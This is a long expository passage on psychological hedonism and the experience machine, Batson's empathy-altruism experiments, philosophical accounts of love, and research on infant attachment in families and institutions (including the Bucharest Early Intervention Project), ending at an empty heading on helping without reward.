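Only the last step directly targets the status quo, so the bias directly accounts for about 12 of the 40 points. It accounts for more if people are also less attached to the status quo when choosing for a stranger, which was part of Weijers's reason for using one. The 12-point figure is uncertain. In an earlier round with slightly different wording, 75 of 124 respondents chose the machine for Boris when he had already spent half his life in one, against 45 of 93 when he had not. Even a test for a difference in one direction only gave a result of borderline statistical significance. With all the changes in place, nearly half of the students still preferred reality for Boris, although it would be much less enjoyable.

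Rowland's result helps to explain why the other half did not. Many people may value both reality and pleasure, and give pleasure more weight when the difference in enjoyment is large. Of the 73 people who chose reality when the two lives were equally happy, only one wrote that it made no difference which life Boris chose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless calls the study badly flawed, because respondents had no option to call the lives equal. Even without that flaw, the result would show only that reality counts for something, because a slight preference is enough to decide between lives that are otherwise equal.

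The philosopher Basil Smith objected to the word "bias" because he thought it rational to hold on to things one values, and a person who leaves the machine in De Brigard's story would lose every friend and every familiar street. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, granted that Smith's account would explain both his own results and De Brigard's about as well as status quo bias does.

In his 2018 talk, Weijers reported a test of how much relationships matter. He asked 140 American adults, recruited online, whether they would accept a machine that would give them vastly more enjoyable lives, with improved copies of their favourite people but no contact with real people. Of these, 42% said they would. He made the same offer to another 101 people, but told them that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. Of this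 group, 68% said they would accept.

Weijers takes the increase to mean that reality is not worth much to people without their families. The result also suggests that many people refused the first offer because they didn't want to leave particular people. A woman may care little about contact with reality in general but a great deal about not leaving her actual sister. Once her sister has gone, she may accept the copy as a consolation, much as a widower keeps photographs. We can't tell from the answers whether she thinks the copy is as good.

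### What the surveys say about motives

Some answers that spoil a test of well-being are still good evidence about motives. When Guido Löhr asked philosophers about the experience machine, some of those who refused gave reasons such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such answers as failures of imagination, since readers are supposed to leave obligations aside and consider only their own good. But when a person can't set her son aside even if asked to, her answer is the kind that is hardest to reconcile with psychological hedonism. Löhr also mentions, in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, that some people refuse the machine for themselves and yet would advise a stranger to enter. These choices look inconsistent as judgments about which life is better, but they make more sense if each refuser has particular people to stay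 for and the stranger has none.

Other answers are of little use for either question because the people who gave them did not take the story as told. Weijers judged that 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine had rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Löhr found such errors or overreactions to the story in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did, so training in philosophy did not make them less common.

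Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes, which may account for some of the increase. It also leaves the person's perception of the world intact. Someone who takes it still sees her real sister and hears the truth about her job, but feels better than the facts warrant. The result suggests that many people would accept feelings that don't fit their circumstances but would refuse to be cut off from those circumstances.

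A hedonist can still explain every refusal to enter the experience machine. The thoughts of floating in a tank and of abandoning one's son are unpleasant now, and perhaps people refuse in order to escape them. Nozick told readers to ignore a few moments of distress before a lifetime of bliss, but people don't always manage to ignore real distress for a later benefit, as when they avoid the dentist. Sober and Wilson thought this reply showed that the experience machine doesn't refute hedonism. But the hedonist then has to explain why the thought of leaving one's son should hurt so much if one doesn't care about him. The reply also makes hedonism harder to test, because any choice can be attributed to a pleasant or unpleasant thought.

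Surveys of imaginary choices also share the weakness that no respondent has felt what the machine offers. The few patients who have been able to stimulate their own brains provide some evidence of what people do once they have felt it.

### Batson's experiments

Daniel Batson, an American social psychologist, looked for a real situation in which a person who wants to relieve someone else's suffering would act differently from a person who wants to relieve her own distress. Both will help if helping is the only way to end their distress. But if leaving is easy, the person who wants to relieve her own distress should be more likely to leave without helping.

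In the two experiments he and his colleagues published in 1981, women students watched what they took to be live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks as part of a study of work under unpleasant conditions. The video was a recording, and Elaine was an actress. She reacted badly to the shocks and explained that she had been thrown against an electric fence as a child. The experimenter then asked the student watching whether she was willing to take Elaine's place for the remaining trials.

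The researchers varied how easily students could escape watching Elaine and how much empathy they felt for her. Escape was easy for students who had agreed to watch only the first two trials, since they could refuse and leave. It was hard for students who had agreed to watch all of them, since they would have to keep watching if they refused. To vary empathy in the first experiment, the researchers showed each student a questionnaire about values and interests, supposedly filled in by Elaine, with answers that either closely matched the student's own or clearly differed from them. They expected students to feel more empathy for Elaine when her answers were similar to their own.

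In the second experiment, the researchers gave every student a placebo. They told some that it would cause warmth and sensitivity, and others that it would cause uneasiness. A student who expected warmth would attribute any tenderness she felt to the pill and see her uneasiness as her reaction to Elaine. A student who expected uneasiness would do the reverse, and so would see her reaction to Elaine as mainly empathy.

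If people help only to end their own distress, easy escape should reduce helping whether empathy is high or low. Under Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis, it should reduce helping only when empathy is low, because people with high empathy want Elaine's suffering to end, and leaving the room doesn't end it. The predictions differ only for students with high empathy and an easy way out. In both experiments, most of these students offered to take the shocks. Among students with low empathy, most left if escape was easy, and most helped if it was hard.

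These results are strong evidence against the simplest form of the distress explanation, but people could have other selfish motives for helping. Empathic people might, for example, feel guiltier if they walked away. To test this, Batson's group later gave people a good excuse for not helping, such as telling them that most others had declined. Those with high empathy still tended to help.

In 1987 Robert Cialdini, another American social psychologist, proposed a different motive: empathy with a suffering person makes people sad, and they help because they have learned since childhood that helping lifts their mood. If they left, they would no longer see the suffering, but they would still be sad. In one of his experiments, some participants believed that a drug would keep their mood from changing for a while, so helping could not improve it. They helped less, even when they felt empathy.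 Batson's group replied with experiments in which people expected something else to cheer them up soon. Those with high empathy still helped at much the same rate. The two groups disagreed about why their results differed. Talk of a mood drug may have distracted Cialdini's participants from the person in need.

In 1997 Cialdini and his colleagues revised the objection, arguing that empathy comes with a sense of oneness. People see something of themselves in the person in need, so helping that person is partly a way of helping themselves. When the researchers took account of how much people felt this overlap, empathy no longer predicted helping. Batson disputed their measurements. But even if the measurements were sound, the help would not obviously be selfish, because a mother who feels that her daughter's troubles are her own still has to do something about the daughter's troubles.

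The original design has a gap, because a student with an easy escape can stop watching Elaine but may expect to keep thinking about her that evening. On Byrnes's model, the thought alone would distress the student. In 2009, Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this possibility by leading some participants to believe they would soon forget about the person in need. Those with high empathy still helped.

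In a 2010 review of the dispute, the philosophers Stephen Stich and John Doris and their colleague Erica Roedder concluded that Batson had seriously weakened several egoistic explanations without proving that altruism exists. That seems right. Each experiment can rule out only the selfish motives that somebody has thought of, but defenders of egoism have had to replace simple motives with more complicated ones. The experiments are evidence that empathy can make people want a stranger to be better off, but each took only a single afternoon, so they don't show how long that wish lasts.

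### Whether values attach only to mental pictures

The objection about mental representations, from the July 2022 exchange, would apply even if psychological hedonism were false. It relies on the fact that a dog owner's brain has no direct access to her dog. Every decision she makes about the dog uses a representation built from sights, sounds and memories, so perhaps she cares only about the representation.

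A choice between two buttons helps to separate the possibilities. The first button makes the dog happy for the rest of its life but leaves the owner believing it is sad. The second makes the dog sad for the rest of its life but leaves her believing it is happy. She knows what each button does when she chooses, but will forget having pressed it.

Suppose someone values a happy dog at +10 and a sad dog at −10. She could imagine each outcome, using everything she now knows, and score how the dog is doing. Or she could score what she will later believe about the dog.

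| Button | The dog | Her later belief | Score by her present model | Score by her later belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Happy | "It is sad" | +10 | −10 |
| Second | Sad | "It is happy" | −10 | +10 |

An owner presses the first button if she judges outcomes by her current understanding of the world, and the second if she judges what she will believe afterward.

Both owners can predict what the buttons do only by using their brains' models, so a choice's dependence on a representation can't show that the chooser values the representation itself. The first owner uses her picture of the dog to work out what will happen to the dog, while the second treats a future picture as the goal. A traveller likewise needs a map to reach Vienna, but he would turn down an offer to redraw it so that Vienna appeared where he was already standing.

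Philosophers describe the difference partly in terms of direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world and needs changing when it doesn't. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, explains that valuing works in the opposite direction. Someone who values a thing is disposed to change the world, or keep it as it is, so that it matches her ideal. The second owner achieves a match by changing the belief, which leaves the dog no better off.

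Most real owners also care about their own contentment. If an owner gives her dog's happiness a weight of 10 and her own contentment a weight of 4, the first button scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the second −10 + 4 = −6, so she presses the first. If her contentment has a weight of 15, the scores become −5 and +5, and she presses the second. So pressing the second button wouldn't prove that an owner doesn't care about her dog.

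A hedonist might still object that the thought of a happy dog is pleasant at the moment of choosing, and that perhaps the owner presses the first button for the sake of that pleasure. The British philosopher G. E. Moore answered this kind of objection in 1903 by distinguishing a pleasant thought from a thought of pleasure. The thought of the dog running about in the garden may be pleasant, and its pleasantness may even cause her to press the button. But she is thinking about, and choosing, the dog running about. If she wanted only pleasure, she could press the second button and have years of it.

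Nobody can build the two buttons, but milder versions of the choice are common. An owner who suspects her dog is ill can take it to the vet and risk bad news, or put off the visit and keep hoping. A man can ask his brother whether he is still drinking, or avoid the subject. People do both, and some avoid a question for months before they ask it. Such cases suggest that the weights differ from person to person and from week to week.

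The objection is right that a person can have false beliefs about something she loves, which misdirect her efforts. If someone swapped the labels on the buttons, the first owner would make her dog miserable while trying to help it, but she would call this a terrible mistake if she found out. The second owner would have no reason to, because she only wanted to believe later that the dog was happy. Deception therefore works on people who care about the world by giving them false beliefs about what they care for, and it need not change what they value.

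### Love for a particular person

People usually love a particular person, not just that person's qualities. The girl could care about something outside her own head and still care only about the kindness, dry humour and good soup her grandmother supplies. But then another old woman with the same qualities would do as well, and a kinder and funnier one would do better. The girl's love would fade as her grandmother grew forgetful and short-tempered, and the neighbours, who can see the same qualities, would love the old woman too. This isn't what usually happens, and even small children often refuse to exchange a favourite toy for what seems to be a perfect copy.

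A person's qualities clearly have some influence on whether others love them. People fall in love with someone's wit, and cruelty can end a marriage. It is harder to say what else love involves, and three philosophers have given different answers.

Niko Kolodny, in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003), held that the reason for loving someone is a relationship with them. The girl has a reason to love her grandmother that the neighbours lack, because she is her granddaughter and they have spent years of afternoons together in the same kitchen. A perfect copy of the grandmother who arrived this morning would not share that history. The reason also survives changes of temper, since the past stays the same. Kolodny's account works less well for love that comes before any relationship, such as a young man's love for someone he has barely spoken to. It can also seem to make the relationship,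 rather than the person, the object of love. Kolodny replied that love involves valuing both. The girl cares about her grandmother for her own sake, and their relationship makes this appropriate.

David Velleman's "Love as a Moral Emotion" (1999) starts from Immanuel Kant's idea that things with a price can be exchanged for others of equal value, while persons have a worth that allows no exchange. Velleman thought love is a vivid awareness of this worth, and that this awareness breaks down people's usual defences against one another. The grandmother's way of laughing or peeling an apple lets the girl see the person in her, but the girl loves the person, not these habits. Since everybody has the same worth, Velleman had to explain why people love so few others. He answered that we can see someone's worth only through their behaviour and appearance, and that each of us can see it only in some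 people. His account is better at explaining why the grandmother cannot be replaced than why the girl loves her in particular. It also has trouble explaining love for dogs and newborn babies, since the worth he had in mind belongs to beings who can reason and care.

Frankfurt denied that love needs any such reason. *The Reasons of Love* (2004) argues that children are precious to their parents because the parents love them, and that this love doesn't come from noticing how valuable the children are. His account easily covers love for babies and dogs, and it explains why a parent asked to justify loving this child and not a more gifted one would have nothing to say. But it appears to allow love for anything. If nothing about the object or a person's history with it could make love appropriate, a man's devotion to a saucer would be no less appropriate than his devotion to his daughter. Frankfurt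 accepted that love has causes, including biological ones, and thought these usually keep people from loving such things.

The accounts also differ over what could undermine love. Suppose that, in the family feud, a parent lies to the girl, saying that the old woman isn't really her grandmother and only looked after her for the money. On Kolodny's view, the lie casts doubt on the girl's reason for loving, and if she believes it, her love may appropriately fade. On Velleman's view, the lie doesn't change the old woman's worth, but it may stop the girl from seeing it. On Frankfurt's view, the girl's love never depended on a reason, so the lie could weaken it only as a cause, as an illness or a drug might, and she could believe every word and still love the old woman.

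## How reliably infants form attachments in families and in institutions

Bowlby's theory predicts that nearly every infant with a regular caregiver will become attached to them. Much of the evidence comes from the Strange Situation, a laboratory procedure lasting less than half an hour that the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed in the 1970s.

### What the Strange Situation measures

*Early Parenting and Infant–Parent Attachment* describes a procedure of eight three-minute episodes, meant to be stressful enough to make an infant of about a year old want the parent. The infant enters an unfamiliar room with the parent and meets a stranger. The parent then goes out twice, first leaving the infant with the stranger and later alone.

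Trained coders watch a recording, paying most attention to the two reunions. They score how far the infant seeks the parent, stays close, resists contact or avoids it, and then assign one of four classifications:

- **Secure** infants go to the parent, accept comfort and soon return to playing.
- **Avoidant** infants keep their distance, for instance by looking away or staying with the toys.
- **Resistant** infants want contact but also fight it, and are hard to console.
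- **Disorganised** infants behave in contradictory or disoriented ways. An infant may cry for the mother and then abruptly avoid her, freeze, or seem afraid of her.

The Strange Situation measures the quality of an infant's attachment, and an infant classified as insecure is still attached. *Practitioner Review* (Opie, Waters and colleagues, 2026), written by 47 attachment researchers and clinicians, lists the idea that a child can be "over-attached" or "under-attached" among the common misconceptions about attachment. An avoidant boy who turns to his blocks when his mother comes back may have learned that she stays closer if he makes no fuss. The classification also applies to a particular relationship, so the same boy can be avoidant with his mother and secure with his grandmother.

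### How common each pattern is

*The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (2023) combines 285 studies of 20,720 pairs of infants and parents. Of the infants, 51.6% were secure, 14.7% avoidant, 10.2% resistant and 23.5% disorganised. The percentages did not differ between mothers and fathers or between boys and girls.

Avoidant and disorganised attachment were both more common in families facing social and economic hardship. Disorganised attachment was also more common when a parent had a mental illness and when the child had been maltreated or adopted from foster or institutional care. But it is not a sign that a particular child has been maltreated, and Opie and colleagues warn that treating it as one can lead authorities to remove children from their homes unnecessarily.

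Much of the apparent fall in secure attachment since the 1980s probably comes from researchers adding a fourth category, disorganised attachment. *Cross-cultural Patterns of Attachment* (Van IJzendoorn and Kroonenberg, 1988) pooled 1,990 classifications and found about 65% secure, 21% avoidant and 14% resistant. It used only those three categories because researchers had not yet made disorganised attachment a standard one. Leaving the disorganised infants out of the 2023 figures gives 67% secure, 19% avoidant and 13% resistant, which is close to the older result. The comparison is rough, since coders in the 1980s would have put those infants into one of the other three groups.

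Neither set of figures shows how many infants have no attachment at all. Researchers usually assume that a bond exists, and coders can classify even an infant who shows very little interest in the adult.

### Whether the procedure suits only some cultures

Critics have called the Strange Situation culture-bound. Being left in a strange room may be familiar to an infant who goes to day care and terrifying to one who has rarely been apart from his mother. Screaming at reunion could therefore reflect an insecure relationship in some countries but only unfamiliarity with separation in others. In the 1980s the debate centred on a few unusual samples. Many infants in Bielefeld, Germany, were avoidant, while many in Sapporo, Japan, and on Israeli kibbutzim were resistant.

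Van IJzendoorn and Kroonenberg checked whether these samples were typical of their countries. Across 32 samples, differences within countries were nearly 1.5 times as large as differences between them. The Tokyo sample was more like two American samples than like the Sapporo sample. Secure attachment was the most common pattern in every sample except Bielefeld, and the other two German samples were much more like those from the rest of western Europe. American samples also varied widely. Insecure attachment was rare in one made up largely of professional families and common in several made up of poor families.

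Their data came from a narrow range of countries, however. Eighteen of the 32 samples were American, and one of the eight groups counted as a country was made up of Chinese families living in the United States. They had no data from Africa or South America. They also conceded that finding the secure pattern everywhere does not prove that it means the same thing everywhere, and that showing this would take evidence from outside the Strange Situation. The 2023 meta-analysis covered more than 20 countries and still found that North American results differed from those elsewhere, particularly in Asia, the Middle East and South America.

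The criticism is therefore a good reason not to treat American percentages as the norm for healthy children, but a weaker reason to doubt that infants elsewhere form attachments. A baby in Sapporo who cannot be consoled after his mother's absence has clearly noticed that it was his mother who left, even though he may be hard to classify.

### Whether the classifications last

A child's attachment classification often changes within a few years. *Early childhood attachment stability and change*, a meta-analysis of children assessed more than once between infancy and the start of school, found a kappa of 0.23 for the four classifications. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the four patterns were as common at both assessments as in the 2023 meta-analysis, about 35% of children would receive the same classification twice by chance, and a kappa of 0.23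 would mean that about 50% did.

When children were classed only as secure or insecure, the correlation was 0.28. If half the children were secure at each assessment, about 64% of those secure at first would still be secure at the second, and 36% of those insecure at first would have become secure. The true stability may be lower, because the meta-analysis found signs that journals prefer to publish significant results.

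Some of the change is measurement error. Two coders who watch the same recording don't always agree, and kappa between coders was 0.63 in *Early Parenting and Infant–Parent Attachment*. An infant may also be tired or ill on the day. But relationships also change, as when a depressed mother recovers or a father loses his job, and a low correlation doesn't distinguish such changes from error.

Insecure infants can become secure as they grow. In the Australian cohort of *Infant and preschool attachment, continuity and relationship to caregiving sensitivity*, 41 of the 73 insecure infants had become secure by preschool age, and 70 of the 88 secure infants were still secure.

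Changes in attachment classification don't show that attachments are short-lived. A girl who was secure with her grandmother at one and resistant at four has become less sure of her grandmother, but she still wants her. To measure how long attachments last, researchers would have to record whether children still seek the same person years later and still miss her when she is away. The low stability is, however, a reason not to treat an early classification as a forecast. *The Predictive Validity of the Strange Situation Procedure* (Nivison, Caldo and colleagues, 2023) cites meta-analyses in which the correlation between early attachment quality and later social competence with other children is only 0.19, which means that early attachment quality accounts for less than 4% of the differences in children's social competence.

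### Infants without a steady caregiver

Nearly all ordinary families provide somebody for an infant to become attached to, but large institutions often don't. Studies of ordinary families can therefore hardly show whether an infant can fail to form any attachment.

In the 1960s the British psychologist Barbara Tizard studied 65 children who had entered residential nurseries in London at birth or soon after. Between the ages of two and four, 24 were adopted and 15 went back to their birth families, while 26 stayed. At four, eight of those 26 were withdrawn and showed no preference for anyone, ten approached strangers as readily as staff, and only the other eight had a preferred caregiver. None of the children living with families were withdrawn, although a minority were still too friendly with strangers.

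The difference between the children who left and those who stayed might not be entirely due to family life, because the children who left were not chosen at random. In London, for example, the nurseries typically did not release red-haired children for adoption, or children whose mothers had mental health problems. If healthier or more appealing children were more likely to find a home, those who left might have done better anyway.

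The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, avoided this problem by assigning children at random. Random assignment was ethically possible because the experiment moved children out of institutions and took none away from a parent. Researchers examined 187 children in the six institutions for infants in Bucharest, Romania, and excluded 51 for medical reasons such as genetic syndromes. The remaining 136 were between 6 and 31 months old, and many had been abandoned at birth. On average, the children had spent about 90% of their lives in institutions, where one caregiver typically looked after 12 children. For comparison, the team recruited 72 children of similar age who lived with their families in the same city.

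Before the random assignment, Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues put 95 of the institutionalised children and 50 of the family-reared children through the Strange Situation (*Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania*, 2005). They included only those over a year old with a mental age of at least 11 months, so that none would be too immature to form an attachment. Family-reared children came with their mothers. Each institutionalised child came with the caregiver staff identified as the child's favourite or, if there was none, with someone who knew the child well. All the adults wore street clothes, so the coders could not tell the groups apart by uniform.

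By the usual classifications, 74% of the family-reared children were secure and 22% disorganised. Among the institutionalised children, 19% were secure, 65% were disorganised, and 13% showed too little attachment behaviour to classify. But these figures understate the difference. The coders also rated how fully each child's attachment had formed, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rating | How the child behaved | In families | In institutions |
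|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A clear, recognisable pattern of attachment | 100% | 3.2% |
| 4 | A pattern, with marked oddities such as prolonged rocking | 0% | 31.6% |
| 3 | A clear preference for the caregiver, shown passively | 0% | 30.5% |
| 2 | A slight preference for the caregiver | 0% | 25.3% |
| 1 | No sign of telling the caregiver from a stranger | 0% | 9.5% |

Every family-reared child, including those classed as disorganised, had a fully formed attachment, but only 3 of the 95 institutionalised children did. Coders had classed 18 of the institutionalised children as secure, yet 14 of those 18 were rated 3 or lower for how fully their attachment had formed. These children may have gone quietly to an adult they knew slightly better than the stranger, which is far from what "secure" means for a child raised in a family.

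More than 3% of the children may have been attached to someone. Zeanah and colleagues tentatively counted ratings of 4 and 5 as real attachments to a particular person, which would put the proportion at about 35%. They had developed the scale for this study and could not yet check it against other measures, so the dividing line is uncertain. Either way, the failure rate was very high, though only 9 children showed no attachment behaviour at all.

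The researchers filmed each child with a caregiver for an hour and a half and rated how warmly and promptly the adult responded. Within the institutions, children who received better care were rated as having more fully formed attachments, even after the researchers allowed for the child's mental development, social competence and amount of interaction with the caregiver. The amount of interaction did not predict the attachment rating. Because the study measured care and attachment at only one point in time, it can't show whether good care produced attachment or whether more responsive children drew better care from busy staff.

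### What foster care changed

Romania's capital had almost no foster care at the time, so the project recruited and trained its own foster parents in 56 homes. Social workers visited them and encouraged them to treat the children as full members of the family. The project assigned half of the 136 children to move to these homes, at an average age of about 23 months, and the other half to stay in usual care. The researchers did not stop the authorities from finding families for the children in usual care, and over the following years 18 of them went to new government foster homes, seven to adoptive parents and two back to their birth families. The analyses compare the children by original assignment, so they probably underestimate the effect of moving from an institution to a family.

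At 42 months the foster children were more securely attached than those in usual care. Smyke, Zeanah and colleagues (2010), in *Placement in Foster Care Enhances Quality of Attachment Among Young Institutionalized Children*, reported the original comparison, and McLaughlin, Zeanah and colleagues (2012), in *Attachment security as a mechanism linking foster care placement*, repeated it with ten more children, separating girls from boys:

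- For girls, the odds of being secure were 12.5 times as high in foster care as in usual care. If 10% of girls in usual care were secure, for example, an odds ratio of this size would mean about 58% in foster care.
- For boys, the odds were about twice as high, but the difference was not statistically significant.

On a nine-point scale of security, which records smaller changes than a yes-or-no classification, both boys and girls in foster care scored significantly higher than those of the same sex in usual care. McLaughlin and colleagues therefore went too far in concluding that foster care helped girls form secure attachments but made no difference to boys. The size of the effect is also very uncertain, because each group had only about 30 children of each sex. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* (Kliewer-Neumann, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), a later German study, followed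 55 newly placed children for a year and found that boys gained more than girls. The boys started out less secure and had caught up by the end.

The Bucharest researchers also tracked the two kinds of behaviour that Tizard had seen, which psychiatrists now treat as separate disorders. A child with reactive attachment disorder is withdrawn and rarely seeks comfort or responds to it. A child with disinhibited social engagement disorder is indiscriminately friendly and may walk off with a stranger. Both disorders are rare and distinct from insecure or disorganised attachment, which is common in ordinary families.

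Withdrawn behaviour fell sharply in foster care. By 30 months of age, after an average of only eight months with their new families, the foster children showed clearly fewer signs of it than children in usual care. At 42 and 54 months they no longer differed detectably from children who had always lived in families, but a difference reappeared at eight years. Children who moved to foster care before 24 months of age did no better on this measure than those who moved later.

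Indiscriminate friendliness was more persistent. It declined over time in both groups, and from 42 months onwards the foster children showed less of it than children in usual care. But at every follow-up, the foster children showed more of it than children who had never lived in an institution. Children placed before 24 months showed less of it than those placed later when assessed at 30 and 54 months, but not at 42 months or eight years. Most of this evidence comes from interviews with caregivers, and a foster mother may notice different things from a nurse watching 12 children.

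Withdrawal and indiscriminate friendliness probably have different causes. At the start of the project, withdrawn children tended to have less fully formed attachments (a correlation of −0.44), but indiscriminate friendliness was not significantly related to attachment formation. Research by the psychologist Kim Chisholm on Romanian children adopted in Canada supports the distinction. The children became more secure with their adoptive mothers between 11 and 39 months after adoption, but those adopted after the age of eight months remained just as friendly with strangers.

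In Germany, Kliewer-Neumann and colleagues found that both kinds of symptoms fell within six months of placement. The children had mostly come from abusive or neglectful families, or from other foster homes, and had milder symptoms to begin with. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened without the new placement.

The Bucharest children are now adults. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* (2024) reports that at 16, those assigned to foster care were less irritable than those assigned to usual care. *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* tested language comprehension at about 18 in 89 of the original 136 children. The supervised trial ended when the children were 54 months old, and local authorities ran the foster homes after that. Differences at 16 or 18 therefore reflect both the early change of surroundings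 and more than a decade of varied experiences afterwards.

### The Romanian children adopted in England

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children who came to England after Romania's communist government fell in December 1989. Their families joined the study in the mid-1990s, along with 52 families who had adopted children under six months old within the United Kingdom. Most of the Romanian children had entered institutions in the first weeks of life. They had spent 1 to 43 months in extreme deprivation, 12.5 on average.

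The length of these children's stays was not randomly assigned, but it was close to random. *Do natural experiments have an important future* explains that virtually no children left the institutions before the government fell. A baby born in the autumn of 1989 might therefore leave after a few months, and one born in 1987 after three years, whatever either child was like. So the children who stayed longest probably did not do so because they already had problems. But adoptive parents could still choose between children, so some selection may remain.

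The risk of lasting difficulties rose sharply among children who had spent more than about six months in an institution. Those who had spent less time there were at no greater risk than the adoptees born in the United Kingdom. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* (2023) reports that, in childhood, 26 of the 101 children who had spent more than six months in an institution showed quasi-autism, a set of marked autistic features that appears after extreme deprivation.

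In their early twenties, adoptees who had spent more than six months in institutions still had higher rates of autistic features, inattention and overactivity, indiscriminate social behaviour and emotional problems, but cognitive impairment had not persisted. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (2026) reports that data are missing for about a quarter of the sample in young adulthood. The researchers found no sign that those who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

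These measures provide little evidence about whether the adoptees love anyone. The closest evidence concerns callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and little concern for other people's feelings. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reviews two analyses of the cohort, at 15 and at about 23. In both, adoptees who had spent at least six months in an institution tended to have more of these traits if they also showed indiscriminate social behaviour. So indiscriminate friendliness may not come with much concern for anyone. But these are correlations within a small group, and many adoptees with the same early history were not like this.

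### How much care is enough, and by what age

To form an attachment, a child seems to need repeated contact with the same adult, or a few adults, who respond at least some of the time. The care need not come from a mother or be particularly good, since even abused children become attached. In the institutions, a long succession of people provided food and shelter, which was rarely enough for a child to form an attachment.

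Changes inside an institution can help. In one Bucharest institution, staff reorganised a unit so that each child had 4 caregivers a week instead of 17. Children on that unit showed fewer signs of both attachment disorders than children on another unit in the same building. This comparison was not a randomised trial, so it is weaker evidence than the foster care trial.

More staff may not be enough. In Greek institutions with one caregiver for every four to six infants, the psychologist Panayiota Vorria and her colleagues classified 66% of the infants as disorganised and 24% as secure. This was close to the Bucharest pattern, despite a much better ratio of caregivers to infants. If disorganised attachment there resembled the kind seen in families, more of the Greek infants were attached than these figures might suggest, but Vorria's team did not separately rate how fully the attachments had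 formed. No study has established how many hours a week an infant needs with one person.

A sensitive period is a stage of development in which an experience has effects that are harder or impossible to produce later. There is little sign that the capacity to form an attachment has one that closes in the first two years. Bucharest children who moved to families after 24 months lost their withdrawn behaviour as thoroughly as those who moved earlier. New bonds can also begin quickly. K. Chase Stovall and Mary Dozier studied ten infants in foster care, using diaries kept by the foster parents, and found that recognisable patterns of attachment behaviour began to appear within days of placement, although short separations easily disrupted them.

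The evidence is less reassuring for indiscriminate friendliness and autistic features. Almost all the children in the English study had entered institutions soon after birth, so those who were deprived for longer were also older when they were adopted. The step at six months looks like the edge of a sensitive period, but the harm might instead depend on the total length of the deprivation, whenever it occurred. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare children who entered institutions at different ages and stayed equally long.

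The Bucharest trial can't settle the matter either. Its youngest children were already six months old when the project began, and most were much older when they moved, so it couldn't show what moving them earlier would have prevented. It also tested only early childhood. Nobody knows whether a child who had no steady caregiver until the age of ten could still form an ordinary attachment.

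## How concern for others develops in children and love in parents

A baby can be firmly attached to his grandmother because she comforts him, without yet caring about her for her own sake. *The emergence of human prosociality* points out that knowing how another person feels is not the same as caring how they feel. A bully, for example, may know exactly what will frighten a classmate.

Babies cry when they hear other babies cry, from the first day or two of life. In experiments cited in *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, infants distinguished recordings of their own cries from another infant's. This counts against the psychoanalytic explanation that newborns cry along because they can't tell another's distress from their own. But a baby who cries along may simply find the sound upsetting, a reaction psychologists call self-distress. They look for concern in children who stay calm enough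 to attend to the other person.

### When concern appears

Martin Hoffman, an American psychologist, held that children cannot feel real concern for others until their second year, when they understand that they are separate people. The usual test of this understanding is to put a red spot on a child's nose and place him in front of a mirror. A child who recognises himself touches his own nose. *When do children begin to care for others?* (Paulus, Becher and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential 1992 study in which Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues combined this test with staged accidents, such as a bumped foot or head. Children who recognised themselves were more likely to show concern and try to help.

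Zahn-Waxler later worked on a study that found concern for others at a much younger age. *Caring babies* (Davidov, Paz and colleagues, 2020) followed 165 Israeli infants from 3 to 18 months of age. At each visit, the infants saw an experimenter pretend to hurt her knee, their mother pretend to hurt her finger, and a video of a crying baby. Coders rated each infant's concern from 0 to 3, using signs such as a sad face or a furrowed brow while the infant watched the victim.

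The average rating was 0.63 at 3 months, 1.02 at 6 months and 1.29 at 18 months. Calm scenes, such as the mother reading aloud from a science textbook, produced ratings of only about 0.25 at 3 and 6 months. About two-thirds of the 3-month-olds showed no self-distress. In a check at 6 months, a coder who could see only the infant, and didn't know what the infant was watching, still gave much higher ratings when someone was in distress. The infants' reactions were mixed, however, and 69% of the 3-month-olds smiled during at least one of the three episodes.

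Paulus and colleagues doubted that such slight changes of expression show concern, since a furrowed brow can also be a sign of surprise. They also thought that a person reading aloud was a poor comparison for a person crying, because only the crying is emotional and unexpected. They followed 127 infants and added an experimenter who laughed. Adding up the changes they report gives these average scores for concern towards the experimenter:

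| Age | Experimenter crying | Experimenter laughing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 10 months | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 14 months | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| 18 months | 1.22 | 0.07 |

The difference was small at 6 months and large by 14 months. At 6 months, infants who scored higher for concern also tended to be more distressed themselves (the correlation was 0.42 when the experimenter cried), but this correlation had faded by 14 months.

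The two teams' data differ less than their conclusions. Both found a slight reaction to distress by 6 months, and neither found a sudden onset, but they disagree about whether the early reaction counts as concern. Davidov and colleagues found that infants who showed more of it at 3 to 6 months were more likely to try to help someone in distress at 18 months. This weakly supports their view, because infants who are more easily stirred by a cry might become more helpful toddlers even if they felt no concern at first. *Developing kind emotions in caring environments* reports that researchers are still divided, and that some place the start of empathy in infancy and others between 18 and 24 months.

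Comforting is easier to interpret than a facial expression. In the Israeli study, no infant tried to help or comfort anyone at 6 months, but 14% did at 12 months and 41% at 18 months. *Early empathy development* reports rare cases at 9 months in both Uganda and the United Kingdom. At 18 months, 37% of the Israeli children tried to help their mother, but only 10% tried to help the experimenter. Yet they showed no more concern for her than for the experimenter, so their concern was not just a form of attachment. They may have needed to feel at ease with someone before acting on it.

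### Helping without reward

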